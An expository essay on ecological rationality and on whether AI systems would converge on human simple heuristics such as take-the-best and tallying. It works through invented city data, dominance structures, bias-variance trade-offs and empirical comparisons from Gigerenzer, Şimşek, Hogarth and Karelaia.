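# Ecological rationality and whether different kinds of minds converge on the same simple heuristics

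## Ecological rationality and the argument for convergence

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a decision rule achieves a goal in a given environment because it fits that environment's structure. It is also the name of a research programme that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their colleagues built on the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist who helped to found artificial intelligence. Researchers write down simple rules of thumb as exact procedures and work out which environments each one does well in.

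Their work on people raises the question of whether AI systems would come to use the same simple rules. If a rule is good because it suits its environment, it may matter little what kind of system applies it, and an AI system that has to make decisions in human environments might end up with the rules people use. But the fact that a rule suits an environment is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI system there would adopt it.

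### Simon's two blades

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described the agent of traditional economics as someone with near-complete knowledge of the environment, stable preferences, and enough skill in calculation to find the action that best serves those preferences. He wanted to replace this agent with an account of rational behaviour that is compatible with the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the kinds of environment where they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* opens with his statement of this task. Simon also noted that some of what he called "the environment" may lie inside the body, since an animal's top speed limits its options just as a physical obstacle does.

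In 1956 Simon turned to the environment itself in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", which presents a formal model of an organism in a maze. He explains in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, that such a creature can meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive. Simon called this kind of agent a satisficer because it takes an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. How well satisficing works depends on the maze. An animal that can see only a short way ahead and store little energy will survive if food lies near most turnings but starve if food is rare. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory, and adds that readers today may find this surprising.

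Simon later proposed a thought experiment about an artificial ant. Suppose engineers build a machine about the size of an ant, with similar legs and senses, and give it a few simple responses, such as climbing a steep slope at an angle and going around an obstacle it cannot get over. Simon expected its path to closely resemble a real ant's, because he thought the path's complicated shape comes far more from the ground than from the ant. This is close to an argument that two kinds of agent will converge. But he had already given the machine the ant's size, gait and senses, so little besides the material was left to differ.

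Simon (1990), in *Invariants of Human Behavior*, compared what shapes rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor" (quoted in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*). Studying only one of the two will not explain the behaviour they produce together.

Simon sometimes gave one blade more weight than the other. In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's uses of the image: an adaptive one, for which Simon is famous, one that explains decisions mainly by cognition, and one that explains them mainly by the environment. The argument for convergence relies on the environmental version. A reader who took the cognitive version as Simon's considered view would expect different minds to decide differently.

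### From bounded to ecological rationality

Simon's term was bounded rationality, but by the time Gigerenzer took up the programme, economists were using it for optimisation under constraints and many psychologists for human proneness to error. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, explains that he and his colleagues chose "ecological rationality" to avoid both meanings. He replaces Simon's first blade with an "adaptive toolbox", which contains the heuristics that an individual or species has, together with the senses and movements they rely on. The other blade is the environment, and he includes the agent's goals in it. A heuristic matches an environment to the extent that it is likely to achieve a given goal there. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, write behaviour as a function of the toolbox and the environment.

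Felin and Koenderink, in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, observe that writers in this tradition tend to describe both blades as constraints, one internal and one external. This is a fair report of their phrasing, but it omits that in Gigerenzer's account a heuristic exploits its environment, using a regularity in the world to replace some of the calculation the agent would otherwise have to do.

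Many economists and psychologists instead judge decisions by their logical consistency. The axioms of expected utility theory require that a person can compare any two options (completeness) and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies these and two further axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) argues that this standard should apply only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence. A lottery is a small world. Chess is not, because no human or machine can list its roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. Planning a picnic is not either, because the planner can't foresee everything that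 might happen.

Outside small worlds, Gigerenzer judges a rule by its accuracy, its speed, and how few facts it needs. He also doubts that inconsistency harms people much. He, Arkes and Hertwig found more than 100 studies of intransitive choice, but none showed a person whom others could repeatedly exploit because of it. He concedes that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none.

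The choice between these standards matters for convergence. Two agents can satisfy every axiom and still disagree about almost everything, because the axioms allow many different tastes and beliefs. Success in an environment leaves less room for disagreement. If one rule picks out the larger of two cities more often than another, it seems to do so no matter who applies it.

### Two rules and ten cities

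In this literature, a heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The mathematician George Pólya used the word in an older, more favorable sense, to mean a tool for finding a proof. Psychologists began to associate heuristics with error only around 1970, through the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

A cue is an observable feature that an agent uses to infer something it cannot observe directly. Gigerenzer's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which changes course at random less often while its sensors register a rising concentration of food. The chemical it senses is the cue for food that it cannot detect from a distance. The substrate is the physical and computational system that runs a rule, such as a brain, an insect's nervous system or a computer.

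Some cues are more trustworthy than others. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right option and W the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs that the cue does not tell apart do not count.

Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants and knows four yes/no facts about each: whether it has an international airport, a first-division football club, a university, and a station on a fast railway line. The ten invented cities below are listed from largest (A) to smallest.

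| City | Airport | Club | University | Fast rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E | yes | no | no | no |
| F | no | yes | yes | yes |
| G | no | no | yes | yes |
| H | no | no | no | yes |
| I | no | no | no | no |
| J | no | no | no | no |
| Right (R) | 19 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong (W) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
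| Validity (v) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Three cities have an airport and seven do not, so the airport cue separates 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The city with the airport is larger in 19 of them, so the cue's validity is 19/21, or about 0.90. The exceptions are E against C and E against D.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, has three rules for comparing two options. The search rule is to look up cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid. The stopping rule is to stop at the first cue on which one option has a "yes" and the other a "no". The decision rule is to infer that the option with the "yes" is larger. To compare E and F, the user looks up the airport first. E has one and F does not, so the user infers that E is larger without looking up the club, the university or the railway. Neither C nor G has an airport, so the user looks up the club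 next. C has one and G does not, so the user infers that C is larger.

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally, and chooses the option with the higher count. Here it checks the cues in any order and stops after all four. E scores one and F scores three, so tallying chooses F.

Take-the-best ignores every cue after the deciding one, and tallying ignores differences in validity. The two rules disagree on E and F, and take-the-best is right, since E is the larger city. D has the same four entries as F, so when E is compared with D, take-the-best again picks E and tallying picks D. But D is larger than E, so this time tallying is right.

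A single pair therefore cannot show which rule is better. Over all 45 pairs of these cities, take-the-best gets 39 right and 4 wrong, and has to guess on 2 pairs because their cues are identical. Tallying gets 33 right and 6 wrong, with 6 ties. With ten other invented cities, tallying could do better. The comparison also favors take-the-best because the validities were calculated from the same cities the rule is tested on. For this reason, Gigerenzer insists on testing heuristics by how well they predict new cases, compared with the best rival methods.

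### The five premises

An argument that AI systems will arrive at human heuristics needs five premises. This five-part form is a reconstruction, and neither Simon nor Gigerenzer lays the argument out this way.

1. *Fit.* How well a rule does depends on the structure of the environment and on the amount of data.
2. *Shared environment.* The AI meets the same structure as people do, and the same scarcity of data.
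3. *Hardware.* Differences in substrate change little about which rule is best.
4. *Search.* The AI's learning finds a rule that fits.
5. *Uniqueness.* Few rules fit, and the human ones are among them.

It follows that the AI arrives at simple heuristics like those of people.

Together, the premises of fit, shared environment and hardware imply that a rule that serves people well in their surroundings would also serve the AI well, but not that the AI will use it. Someone could accept all three, agree that a given system ought to use take-the-best, and still expect its training to produce something worse. The search premise rules this out. Uniqueness then rules out the system settling on an equally good rule that is quite unlike anything human.

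Gigerenzer counts goals as part of the environment, so the list does not include them separately. If an AI had to answer within a millisecond, while a person had a minute and cared only about being right, the premise that they share an environment would be false, even if both were judging the same cities.

### What Gigerenzer defends and what the argument adds

Gigerenzer defends the programme's central thesis, that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits its environment. He argues that when the cues in an environment meet certain mathematical conditions, people ought to rely on take-the-best rather than a linear model, which gives every cue a weight and adds them up. The amount of data matters because of bias and variance, two parts of prediction error. Bias is what a model gets wrong on average, and variance is how much its predictions change with the sample it learned from.

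The argument for convergence adds to ecological rationality the assumption that different minds share an environment, and Gigerenzer's definition of "environment" makes that assumption harder to defend. He means the world as an animal or a person experiences it, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an *Umwelt*, not a full physical description of the surroundings. So two agents in the same town share an environment only to the extent that they have the same cues, options and goals. A traveller who guesses the sizes of cities from their airports and football clubs does not share an environment with a system that has the census in its memory.

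The premise that different hardware can run the same heuristics has partial support. Gigerenzer points out that a pocket calculator can carry out the 1/N rule, which divides a sum of money equally among N investments, and tallying also requires only calculation. He reserves the term "embodied heuristic" for rules that need particular senses or movements, and for those the premise looks much less safe. He also cites the view of computer scientists that most interesting problems are intractable in any implementation, "be it neural or machine", so even a fast computer cannot simply calculate the best answer to them and do without heuristics.

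His illustration is the shortest round trip through the 50 largest American cities, which has some 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> possible routes, more than any computer could check. The example is weaker than it looks, because as early as 1954 mathematicians proved that a particular tour of 49 American cities was the shortest, using a method that does not list the routes. Which problems can be solved depends partly on the algorithm and the machine. Even when neither people nor computers can solve a problem exactly, it follows only that both need shortcuts. A system that can try a billion routes may well do best with a different shortcut from the one that suits a campaign manager with a map.

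Simon himself drew the relevant distinction in an essay on two senses of rationality. He argued that, once an agent's goals are given, the environment alone determines which behaviour is appropriate to them, while how efficiently the agent can work out that behaviour depends on its computing system. The hardware premise is plausible for the question of which behaviour is appropriate. But a heuristic is a procedure for working something out, so the agent's computational capacities, the other blade of Simon's scissors, matter too.

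Simon did believe that minds and computers run the same kinds of process. In a letter printed in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he refused to call this a metaphor, because he regarded his programs as psychological theories. One of them, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs with heuristics such as comparing the present state with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace the idea to the computer as a new tool, whose properties psychologists then ascribed to the mind. Simon himself wrote that, since computers work serially, it was natural to suppose that people do. Some of the resemblance between minds and computers may therefore come from modeling the theory on computers.

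The search premise is also an addition. Gigerenzer writes about heuristics that organisms inherit or learn, and he cites experiments in which people did find fitting ones. The participants included students, airport customs officers, police officers and burglars, and a large proportion of them relied on take-the-best in situations that suit it. Those people arrived at the rule through evolution, culture and practice. A training algorithm is a different process with different starting assumptions, so we can't infer from these experiments which rule it will reach.

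Uniqueness has the least support in his texts. He recommends take-the-best over linear models under stated conditions, but his advice doesn't cover all the other rules that someone might devise. Under those conditions, take-the-best chooses the same option as a linear rule with the same order of cues. Similarly, among the ten invented cities, take-the-best and tallying give the same answer in 33 of the 45 pairs and opposite answers in only six. An AI that agreed with a person on most of those pairs might be using either rule, or a third.

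When two rules are equally accurate, Gigerenzer prefers the heuristic because it takes less effort. That is a good reason for a person who has to look up each fact, but a computer that already has all four facts in memory saves almost no effort by using the heuristic. The case for choosing it over an equally accurate rule therefore depends on how much effort computation takes for the agent.

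## Environmental structures that make simple rules accurate

The premise of fit is that a rule's success depends on the structure of its environment. It is easiest to examine when someone already knows how much each cue should count, because mistakes in estimating the weights then play no part. Suppose that the quantity in question, such as a city's population, is close to a weighted sum of the cues. Anyone who knows the weights can compare options A and B by working out

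w<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub>,

where w<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first of k cues and Δ<sub>1</sub> is A's value on that cue minus B's. If the total is positive, the linear rule chooses A, and if it is negative, B. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, points out that only the signs of the weights and their relative sizes affect the choice, so doubling every weight changes nothing. In many comparisons an agent can do without the relative sizes too, and a much simpler rule then makes the same choice.

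### Weights that later cues cannot overturn

If four yes/no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones. Such weights are called noncompensatory, because an advantage on lower-weighted cues can never make up for a disadvantage on a higher-weighted one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that with yes/no cues and noncompensatory weights, take-the-best and the linear rule always make the same choices, provided that take-the-best looks up the cues in descending order of weight.

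The proof starts from the first cue on which the two options differ. The options are equal on all earlier cues, so those cues add nothing to the difference between their scores. The deciding cue adds its full weight in favour of one option. Even if every later cue favours the other option, their combined weight is less than the deciding cue's, so the first option still scores higher. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each option's score is a four-digit binary number. People compare two numbers of equal length the same way, reading from the left and stopping at the first digit that differs.

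If the weights are instead compensatory, such as 5, 4, 3 and 2, an option that has only the first cue scores 5, and an option that has the other three scores 9. The linear rule chooses the second option, but take-the-best stops at the first cue and chooses the first option.

How much harm this does depends on how often such pairs occur. Four yes/no cues allow 16 profiles, which make 120 pairs. The table compares the two heuristics with the linear rule when each pair occurs once. The right-hand column leaves out three pairs because the linear rule ties on them.

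| Rule | Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Weights 5, 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | same choice in 120 | same in 110, opposite in 7 |
| Tallying | same in 84, opposite in 9, tie in 27 | same in 91, opposite in 0, tie in 26 |

With the compensatory weights, take-the-best still agrees with the linear rule in 94% of the pairs. Tallying, with guesses on ties, agrees in about 89% on average. Making the weights almost equal, while keeping their order, does not put tallying ahead, because it still requires guessing on 27 pairs, whereas take-the-best disagrees with the linear rule on at most ten. Tallying becomes equivalent to the linear rule only when all the weights are exactly equal.

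Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, worked through the smaller case of three yes/no cues, which allow 28 pairs of different profiles. Take-the-best makes no errors on these pairs if the weights are noncompensatory and one error if they are compensatory. They also examined a hybrid that counts the cues and uses take-the-best only to break ties. With three cues and compensatory weights, the hybrid makes no errors. It also matches the linear rule on every pair in the right-hand column above, but it takes more work than either counting or take-the-best alone.

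If cues are independent given which option is larger, researchers can calculate the right weight for each cue from its validity v alone, as log(v / (1 − v)). *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) applies the noncompensatory condition to these weights. Cues with validities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 have weights of about 2.94, 1.10, 0.41 and 0.20, which meet the condition. Three cues with validities of 0.70 have equal weights and fail it, because two of them together outweigh the third.

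The cues for the ten invented cities don't meet the condition either. Their weights are 2.25, 1.61, 1.39 and 0.69, and the last three add up to 3.69, far more than the first. The linear rule with these weights gets 38 of the 45 pairs right, and take-the-best gets 39. Take-the-best is guaranteed to match the linear rule when the condition holds, but it can also do well when the condition doesn't hold.

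### Pairs in which the size of the weights does not matter

One reason simple rules can do as well as a linear rule is dominance. Option A dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Every weighted cue difference between A and B is then zero or positive, so the linear rule chooses A whatever the sizes of the weights. Tallying and take-the-best also choose A, with any order of cues. An agent needs to know only whether higher or lower values of each cue are better.

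Among the ten cities, one city dominates the other in 32 of the 45 pairs. Take-the-best and tallying gave the same answer on all 32 of these pairs and on one other. The dominating city is not always the larger one, however. City D has everything that C has and a university as well, but C is larger, so every sensible rule gets this pair wrong.

Cumulative dominance covers more pairs but also requires knowing the order of the weights. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of American coins. One pile has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. Neither pile dominates the other, since the first has more one-dollar coins and the second has more fifty-cent coins. But the running counts of coins, starting from the most valuable, are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. The first pile is ahead at every step, so someone who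 knew only the order of the coins' values could be sure it is worth more.

The proof rewrites the sum. For three cues,

w<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>Δ<sub>3</sub> = (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)Δ<sub>1</sub> + (w<sub>2</sub> − w<sub>3</sub>)(Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub>) + w<sub>3</sub>(Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + Δ<sub>3</sub>).

If the weights are positive and decreasing, w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> − w<sub>3</sub> and w<sub>3</sub> are all positive. The linear rule's score for A minus its score for B is the sum of these three numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding running total of A's lead over B. When no running total is negative and at least one is positive, this sum is positive and the linear rule chooses A. Take-the-best also chooses A, and so does tallying unless it ends in a tie.

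In the four-cue case, simple dominance determines the better option in 65 of the 120 pairs, and cumulative dominance does so in 110. In those 110 pairs, the linear rule chooses the same option with any four positive weights in the same order. The sizes of the weights matter only in the other ten, which are the seven pairs where take-the-best chose wrongly with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the three where the linear rule tied.

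This makes it hard to tell how much of a heuristic's success is due to the heuristic itself. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore propose a minimal benchmark that chooses the dominant option if there is one and guesses otherwise. With three cues, it is expected to get 23.5 of the 28 pairs right, or 84%, so take-the-best can beat it by at most 16 percentage points. When they added noise, meaning variation in the outcome that no cue predicts, take-the-best and similar rules did not do much better than the benchmark.

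### Overlapping cues and cues that rarely differ

A cue helps only if it differs between the options being compared. Suppose that city A is the national capital. A capital cue would have a validity of 1, since A is the largest city, but it would separate only nine of the 45 pairs. Someone who used that cue alone and guessed on the other 36 pairs could expect 27 correct answers. The airport cue has a validity of 0.90 but separates 21 pairs, so someone who used it the same way could expect 31. A yes/no cue separates the most pairs when half the options have it, which among ten cities is 25 of the 45. When a cue doesn't differ between two options, take-the-best goes on to the next cue, which means looking up more facts.

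Cues can also be redundant. Seven of the ten cities have either both a university and fast rail or neither, so a person who knows about one can often guess the other. When cues overlap this much, the later ones mostly repeat the first, and ignoring them loses little accuracy. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a simulation by Barbara Fasolo and colleagues in which people choose among 21 options with six attributes each. When the attributes had unequal weights, a single attribute was enough to capture at least 90% of the total value. When the attributes tended to rise and fall together, weighting them equally or unequally made little difference.

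Redundancy does not always favour take-the-best. In *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) found that take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying when cues depend on each other and people could plausibly handle the number of cues and options. But they also found that tallying can be the most accurate, and so can Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but looks up cues in random order.

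### How common the structures are

To find out whether real environments have these structures, Şimşek collected 51 datasets from fields including biology, economics, medicine, sport and transportation. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects, described by 3 to 21 attributes. She analysed each dataset twice, once with its original numbers and once after splitting every numeric attribute at the median to make a yes/no cue. The benchmark was a linear rule whose weights came from a regression that penalised large weights and excluded the two objects being compared. On average, the linear rule was right in 79% of comparisons with numeric cues and 74% with yes/no cues.

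The table gives medians across the 51 datasets. The lexicographic rule in the last two rows works like take-the-best but orders its cues by the linear rule's weights. The dominance figures also include pairs that the linear rule cannot tell apart.

| | Numeric cues | Yes/no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 16% | 54% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| Pairs in which the first differing cue gives the linear rule's choice | 85% | 96% |
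| Accuracy of the lexicographic rule, as a share of the linear rule's | 96% | 99.6% |

Noncompensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted linear rules had them. But the first cue that differed still gave the linear rule's answer in nearly every pair, because the lesser cues seldom all favor the other option. Judging by the weights alone would therefore have badly underestimated take-the-best. The same pattern appears with just four cues weighted 5, 4, 3 and 2.

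With numeric cues, the share of pairs in which the first differing cue gave the same answer as the linear rule ranged from 49% to 99% across datasets. Agreement is harder to get with numeric cues because the proof for noncompensatory weights assumes cues that take only two values. If one house is slightly larger than another but much older, the linear rule can pick the newer house even when size has twice the weight of age. The yes/no versions suit the heuristics better, but partly because splitting the numbers discards information, which lowered the linear rule's accuracy by about five points.

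Şimşek's lexicographic rule takes the directions and order of its cues from the linear rule. She therefore concludes that heuristics can succeed in natural environments by imitating a linear model, but does not claim that any particular heuristic will. An agent that puts the cues in a worse order would do less well.

### Most moves in Tetris

Tetris is a harder case than comparing two houses, because each decision depends on what the next piece will be and changes the positions that follow. Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016) looked for the same structures in this game in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a grid, and the player decides where each one lands. Programs that play the game usually score each possible placement as a weighted sum of features, such as how many holes it leaves. They used the weights of a strong program called BCTS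 as their benchmark and examined positions from games that BCTS and people had played.

Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, report that a falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. Simple dominance cuts these to 3, and cumulative dominance cuts them to 1. So at a typical move, a player who knows only which features are good or bad and how they rank can pick out the placement that BCTS would choose. The 2016 study also found simple dominance in backgammon.

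An older Tetris program played well with crude weights. Pierre Dellacherie chose six features and set their weights by trial and error. He gave the number of holes a weight of 4 and every other feature a weight of 1, with a plus or minus sign for direction, which is close to tallying. According to Algorta and Şimşek, his program cleared 660,000 lines a game on average and was the best artificial player until 2008. Later programs with more features and algorithmically tuned weights cleared tens of millions, so exact weights do improve scores over a long game. Yet one of those algorithms, which searched by simulated evolution, arrived at weights very close to Dellacherie's.

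One referee of *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, worried that the result comes down to good feature engineering, since it's obvious to anyone who knows the game why these features would rule out bad moves. The worry is reasonable because whether one option dominates another depends on the features used to describe them, and people chose the features of BCTS by hand. An agent with only the raw squares of the grid would have to find the features first.

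Another referee asked whether any linear function with random weights and features would show the same pattern. If eight numeric features varied independently, one placement would dominate another in fewer than 1% of pairs, so chance does not explain how simple dominance removes most of the placements in Tetris. Cumulative dominance, however, would hold in about 39% of pairs by chance if those features were also on the same scale, and 17 placements make 136 pairs. Much of the final step from three placements to one could therefore come from knowing the order of any eight weights and have little to do with Tetris.

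### Matching rules to environments

Dominance makes rules agree. To find out which is better when they disagree, researchers need to compare them across environments that differ in a controlled way. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, did this for decisions with three numeric cues. They derived equations that give a rule's expected accuracy from the cues' validities, which here means their correlations with the outcome, and from the cues' correlations with one another. They varied how steeply validity falls from the best cue to the worst, how much the cues overlap, and how much noise there is. Their version of take-the-best uses a cue to tell two options apart only if the options differ on it by at least half a standard deviation.

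| Validities of the cues | Overlap between cues | Rules that did best among the heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Low | Tallying |
| Each half the one before | Low | Take-the-best |
| Each half the one before | High | The best single cue |
| Falling more gently | Low | Tallying and take-the-best |
| Falling more gently | High | The best single cue, among others |

The pattern agrees with the proofs. Steeply declining validities favour take-the-best for the same reason that noncompensatory weights do, and when cues overlap heavily, even a second cue is unnecessary. In the fourth row, tallying did better than take-the-best when the best cue's correlation with the outcome was below 0.50.

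More overlap or noise also brought the rules closer together, so the choice of rule mattered less. Across the cases examined, sensible rules disagreed in 8% to 30% of decisions. The way errors were penalized changed the size of the differences in expected loss but not the ranking of the rules.

### Conditions on the environment and the agent's part

Noncompensatory weights, dominance, overlap and the share of pairs that a cue tells apart all depend on the cues and the outcome, not on the machine that runs the rule. A brain and a computer that have the same cues for the same cities face the same 32 dominated pairs. This supports the premise that hardware has little effect on which rule is best, but agreement on these pairs would be weak evidence that the two had converged on the same rule.

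Whether a heuristic or the linear rule is more accurate also depends on the agent. Hogarth and Karelaia measured how well a person carries out the linear rule on a scale where 1 means perfect weights applied with perfect consistency. When cues are equally valid and overlap little, a person needs to reach 0.62 before the linear rule beats relying on a single cue. In one environment with unequal validities, the threshold is 0.80. A computer that knows the weights and applies them consistently scores 1, while a tired recruiter may well score below 0.62, so the two could do best with different rules in the same environment.

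One objection to the programme is that researchers often identify these conditions after the fact. They see take-the-best succeed, look for a structure that explains it, and then say the environment suits the rule. Hogarth and Karelaia make a version of this objection themselves. Researchers in the early studies found that take-the-best predicted better than tallying and multiple regression in many datasets, but they paid little attention to whether those datasets happened to favour it. In 2000 James Shanteau and Rickey Thomas built artificial environments that they expected to be friendly or unfriendly to particular rules, and the rules did well or badly as expected. Shanteau and Thomas did not address how often friendly environments occur in ordinary life.

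Şimşek's survey partly answers that question, since it covers 51 datasets regardless of how well heuristics did in them. She also replies to a narrower criticism, that noncompensatory weights and similar structures help to explain only how well a rule matches the data it was fitted to. The proofs hold for a linear rule however its weights were chosen, and in her study the weights always came from objects other than the two being compared, so the lexicographic rule was highly accurate on new cases. Hogarth and Karelaia's equations also answer the objection, because they predict which rule will be most accurate before anyone has made a choice.

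These replies show that the structures help with prediction and that natural datasets often have them, but not that an agent can tell which structure it is facing. Hogarth and Karelaia write that heuristics are simple to use but require "maps" of when to employ each one. In their studies and in Şimşek's, the researcher identifies the structure using the true correlations or a regression on every other object in the dataset. Someone who has seen only a dozen cities has to estimate even the order of the cues from those cities.

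## Scarce data and the errors of complex models

A learner that has seen only a dozen cities will misjudge some of the cues, and it would have misjudged others if it had seen a different dozen. The more quantities a rule has to estimate from those cities, the more of these errors it includes. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this in *Homo Heuristicus* to explain why a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses all of it.

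Using less information or computation can give more accurate decisions, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call a less-is-more effect. Many researchers had assumed instead that people who use heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort, and that using more information and computation could never hurt if it took no effort.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that cases with cue values x have an average outcome f(x), and that a single outcome y differs from this average by some noise ε. A learner fits its rule to a sample of n cases and then predicts h(x) for a new case. A different sample would have produced a different prediction, so let m(x) be the average prediction over all samples of that size. The expected squared error for a new case is then

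average of (y − h(x))² = (f(x) − m(x))² + average of (h(x) − m(x))² + average of ε².

The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. The equation follows from writing the error y − h(x) as the sum of f(x) − m(x), m(x) − h(x) and ε, and squaring it. The cross products average to zero because h(x) equals m(x) on average and the noise in a new case is independent of the sample.

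Noise sets a lower limit on the average error of any rule. Bias arises when a rule cannot represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Variance tends to grow with the number of free parameters (the quantities a learner sets from the data) and to shrink as the sample gets larger.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented place where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to samples of 30 noisy observations. Every polynomial of degree 3 or higher can reproduce a cubic curve and so has no bias, but prediction error rose with each degree above 3 because the extra terms fitted the noise. A polynomial of degree 2 cannot reproduce the curve, yet it predicted better than one of degree 10.

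### Five cues and forty observations

The same thing happens with weighted cues. Suppose that an outcome depends on five cues in this way:

y = 0.65x<sub>1</sub> + 0.55x<sub>2</sub> + 0.50x<sub>3</sub> + 0.45x<sub>4</sub> + 0.35x<sub>5</sub> + ε.

The cues are uncorrelated, and each cue and the noise have a variance of 1. The learner does not know the weights.

One option is to estimate all five weights by ordinary regression. The squared error in each estimated weight averages about 1/n, and because the cues are uncorrelated and have unit variance, it adds the same amount to the squared prediction error. The five weights together add about 5/n. The regression has no bias because it has the same form as the true model.

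Another option is to add up the five cues and multiply the total by a single number. The best choice of that number is 0.50, the average of the true weights, and estimating it adds about 1/n. But the rule goes on treating the first cue as though its weight were 0.50 when it is really 0.65, which costs 0.15², or 0.0225. Over all five cues the squared bias is

0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.05,

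and no amount of data reduces it. The table shows what each method adds to the noise.

| Observations (n) | Five estimated weights: 5/n | Equal weights with one estimated scale: 1/n + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 80 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

Equal weights predict better with fewer than 80 observations, and regression predicts better with more. These formulas are approximations that slightly understate the errors in small samples. If the cues and the noise are normally distributed, the exact crossing point is 86. The advantage of equal weights is modest because the noise adds 1 to every entry. At 40 observations, they lower the total error from 1.125 to 1.075, about 4%.

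The crossing point depends on the environment. Doubling the variance of the noise moves it to 160 observations. Doubling each weight's distance from the average, which gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, raises the squared bias to 0.20 and moves the crossing point down to 20. The premise of fit therefore has to include the amount of data as well as the structure, because the better rule can differ between a learner who has seen 40 cases and one who has seen 200, even when the same world generates the cues.

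These formulas don't include the speed or memory of the machine. A student working by hand and a supercomputer will get the same five weights, with the same errors, if both fit the same 40 cases by ordinary regression. A learner can reduce variance by getting more observations or by changing its method, for example by using Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the weights towards values expected in advance, or by starting from a predictor pretrained on other data.

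The example is about estimating a quantity. When the task is instead to choose the larger of two options, errors in the weights matter only if they reverse the choice. In a dominated pair, they can do so only if an estimated weight has the wrong sign.

### Twenty environments

In the 1970s Robin Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that equal weights predict almost as well as multiple regression and sometimes better. Their comparison was slightly unfair, because they tested the regression, but not the equal weights, on new data. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on applied regression, and turned each into a series of paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate or which of two mammals sleeps longer. They fitted every method to one half of the data and tested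 it on the other half. The table gives averages over the 20 datasets, which had a mean of 7.7 cues.

| Rule | Cues looked up | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on data it had already seen, but its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while that of each heuristic fell four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at the time how take-the-best would compare. Experienced decision theorists expected it to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody guessed it would do better.

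The gap is three points on average, and an average over 20 datasets doesn't show which rule did better on which dataset. Minimalist, which looks up the cues in random order, used the least information and came last, so ignoring information does not help by itself. It has to estimate even less than take-the-best does, but it ignores the order of the cues, which evidently mattered more than the reduction in variance.

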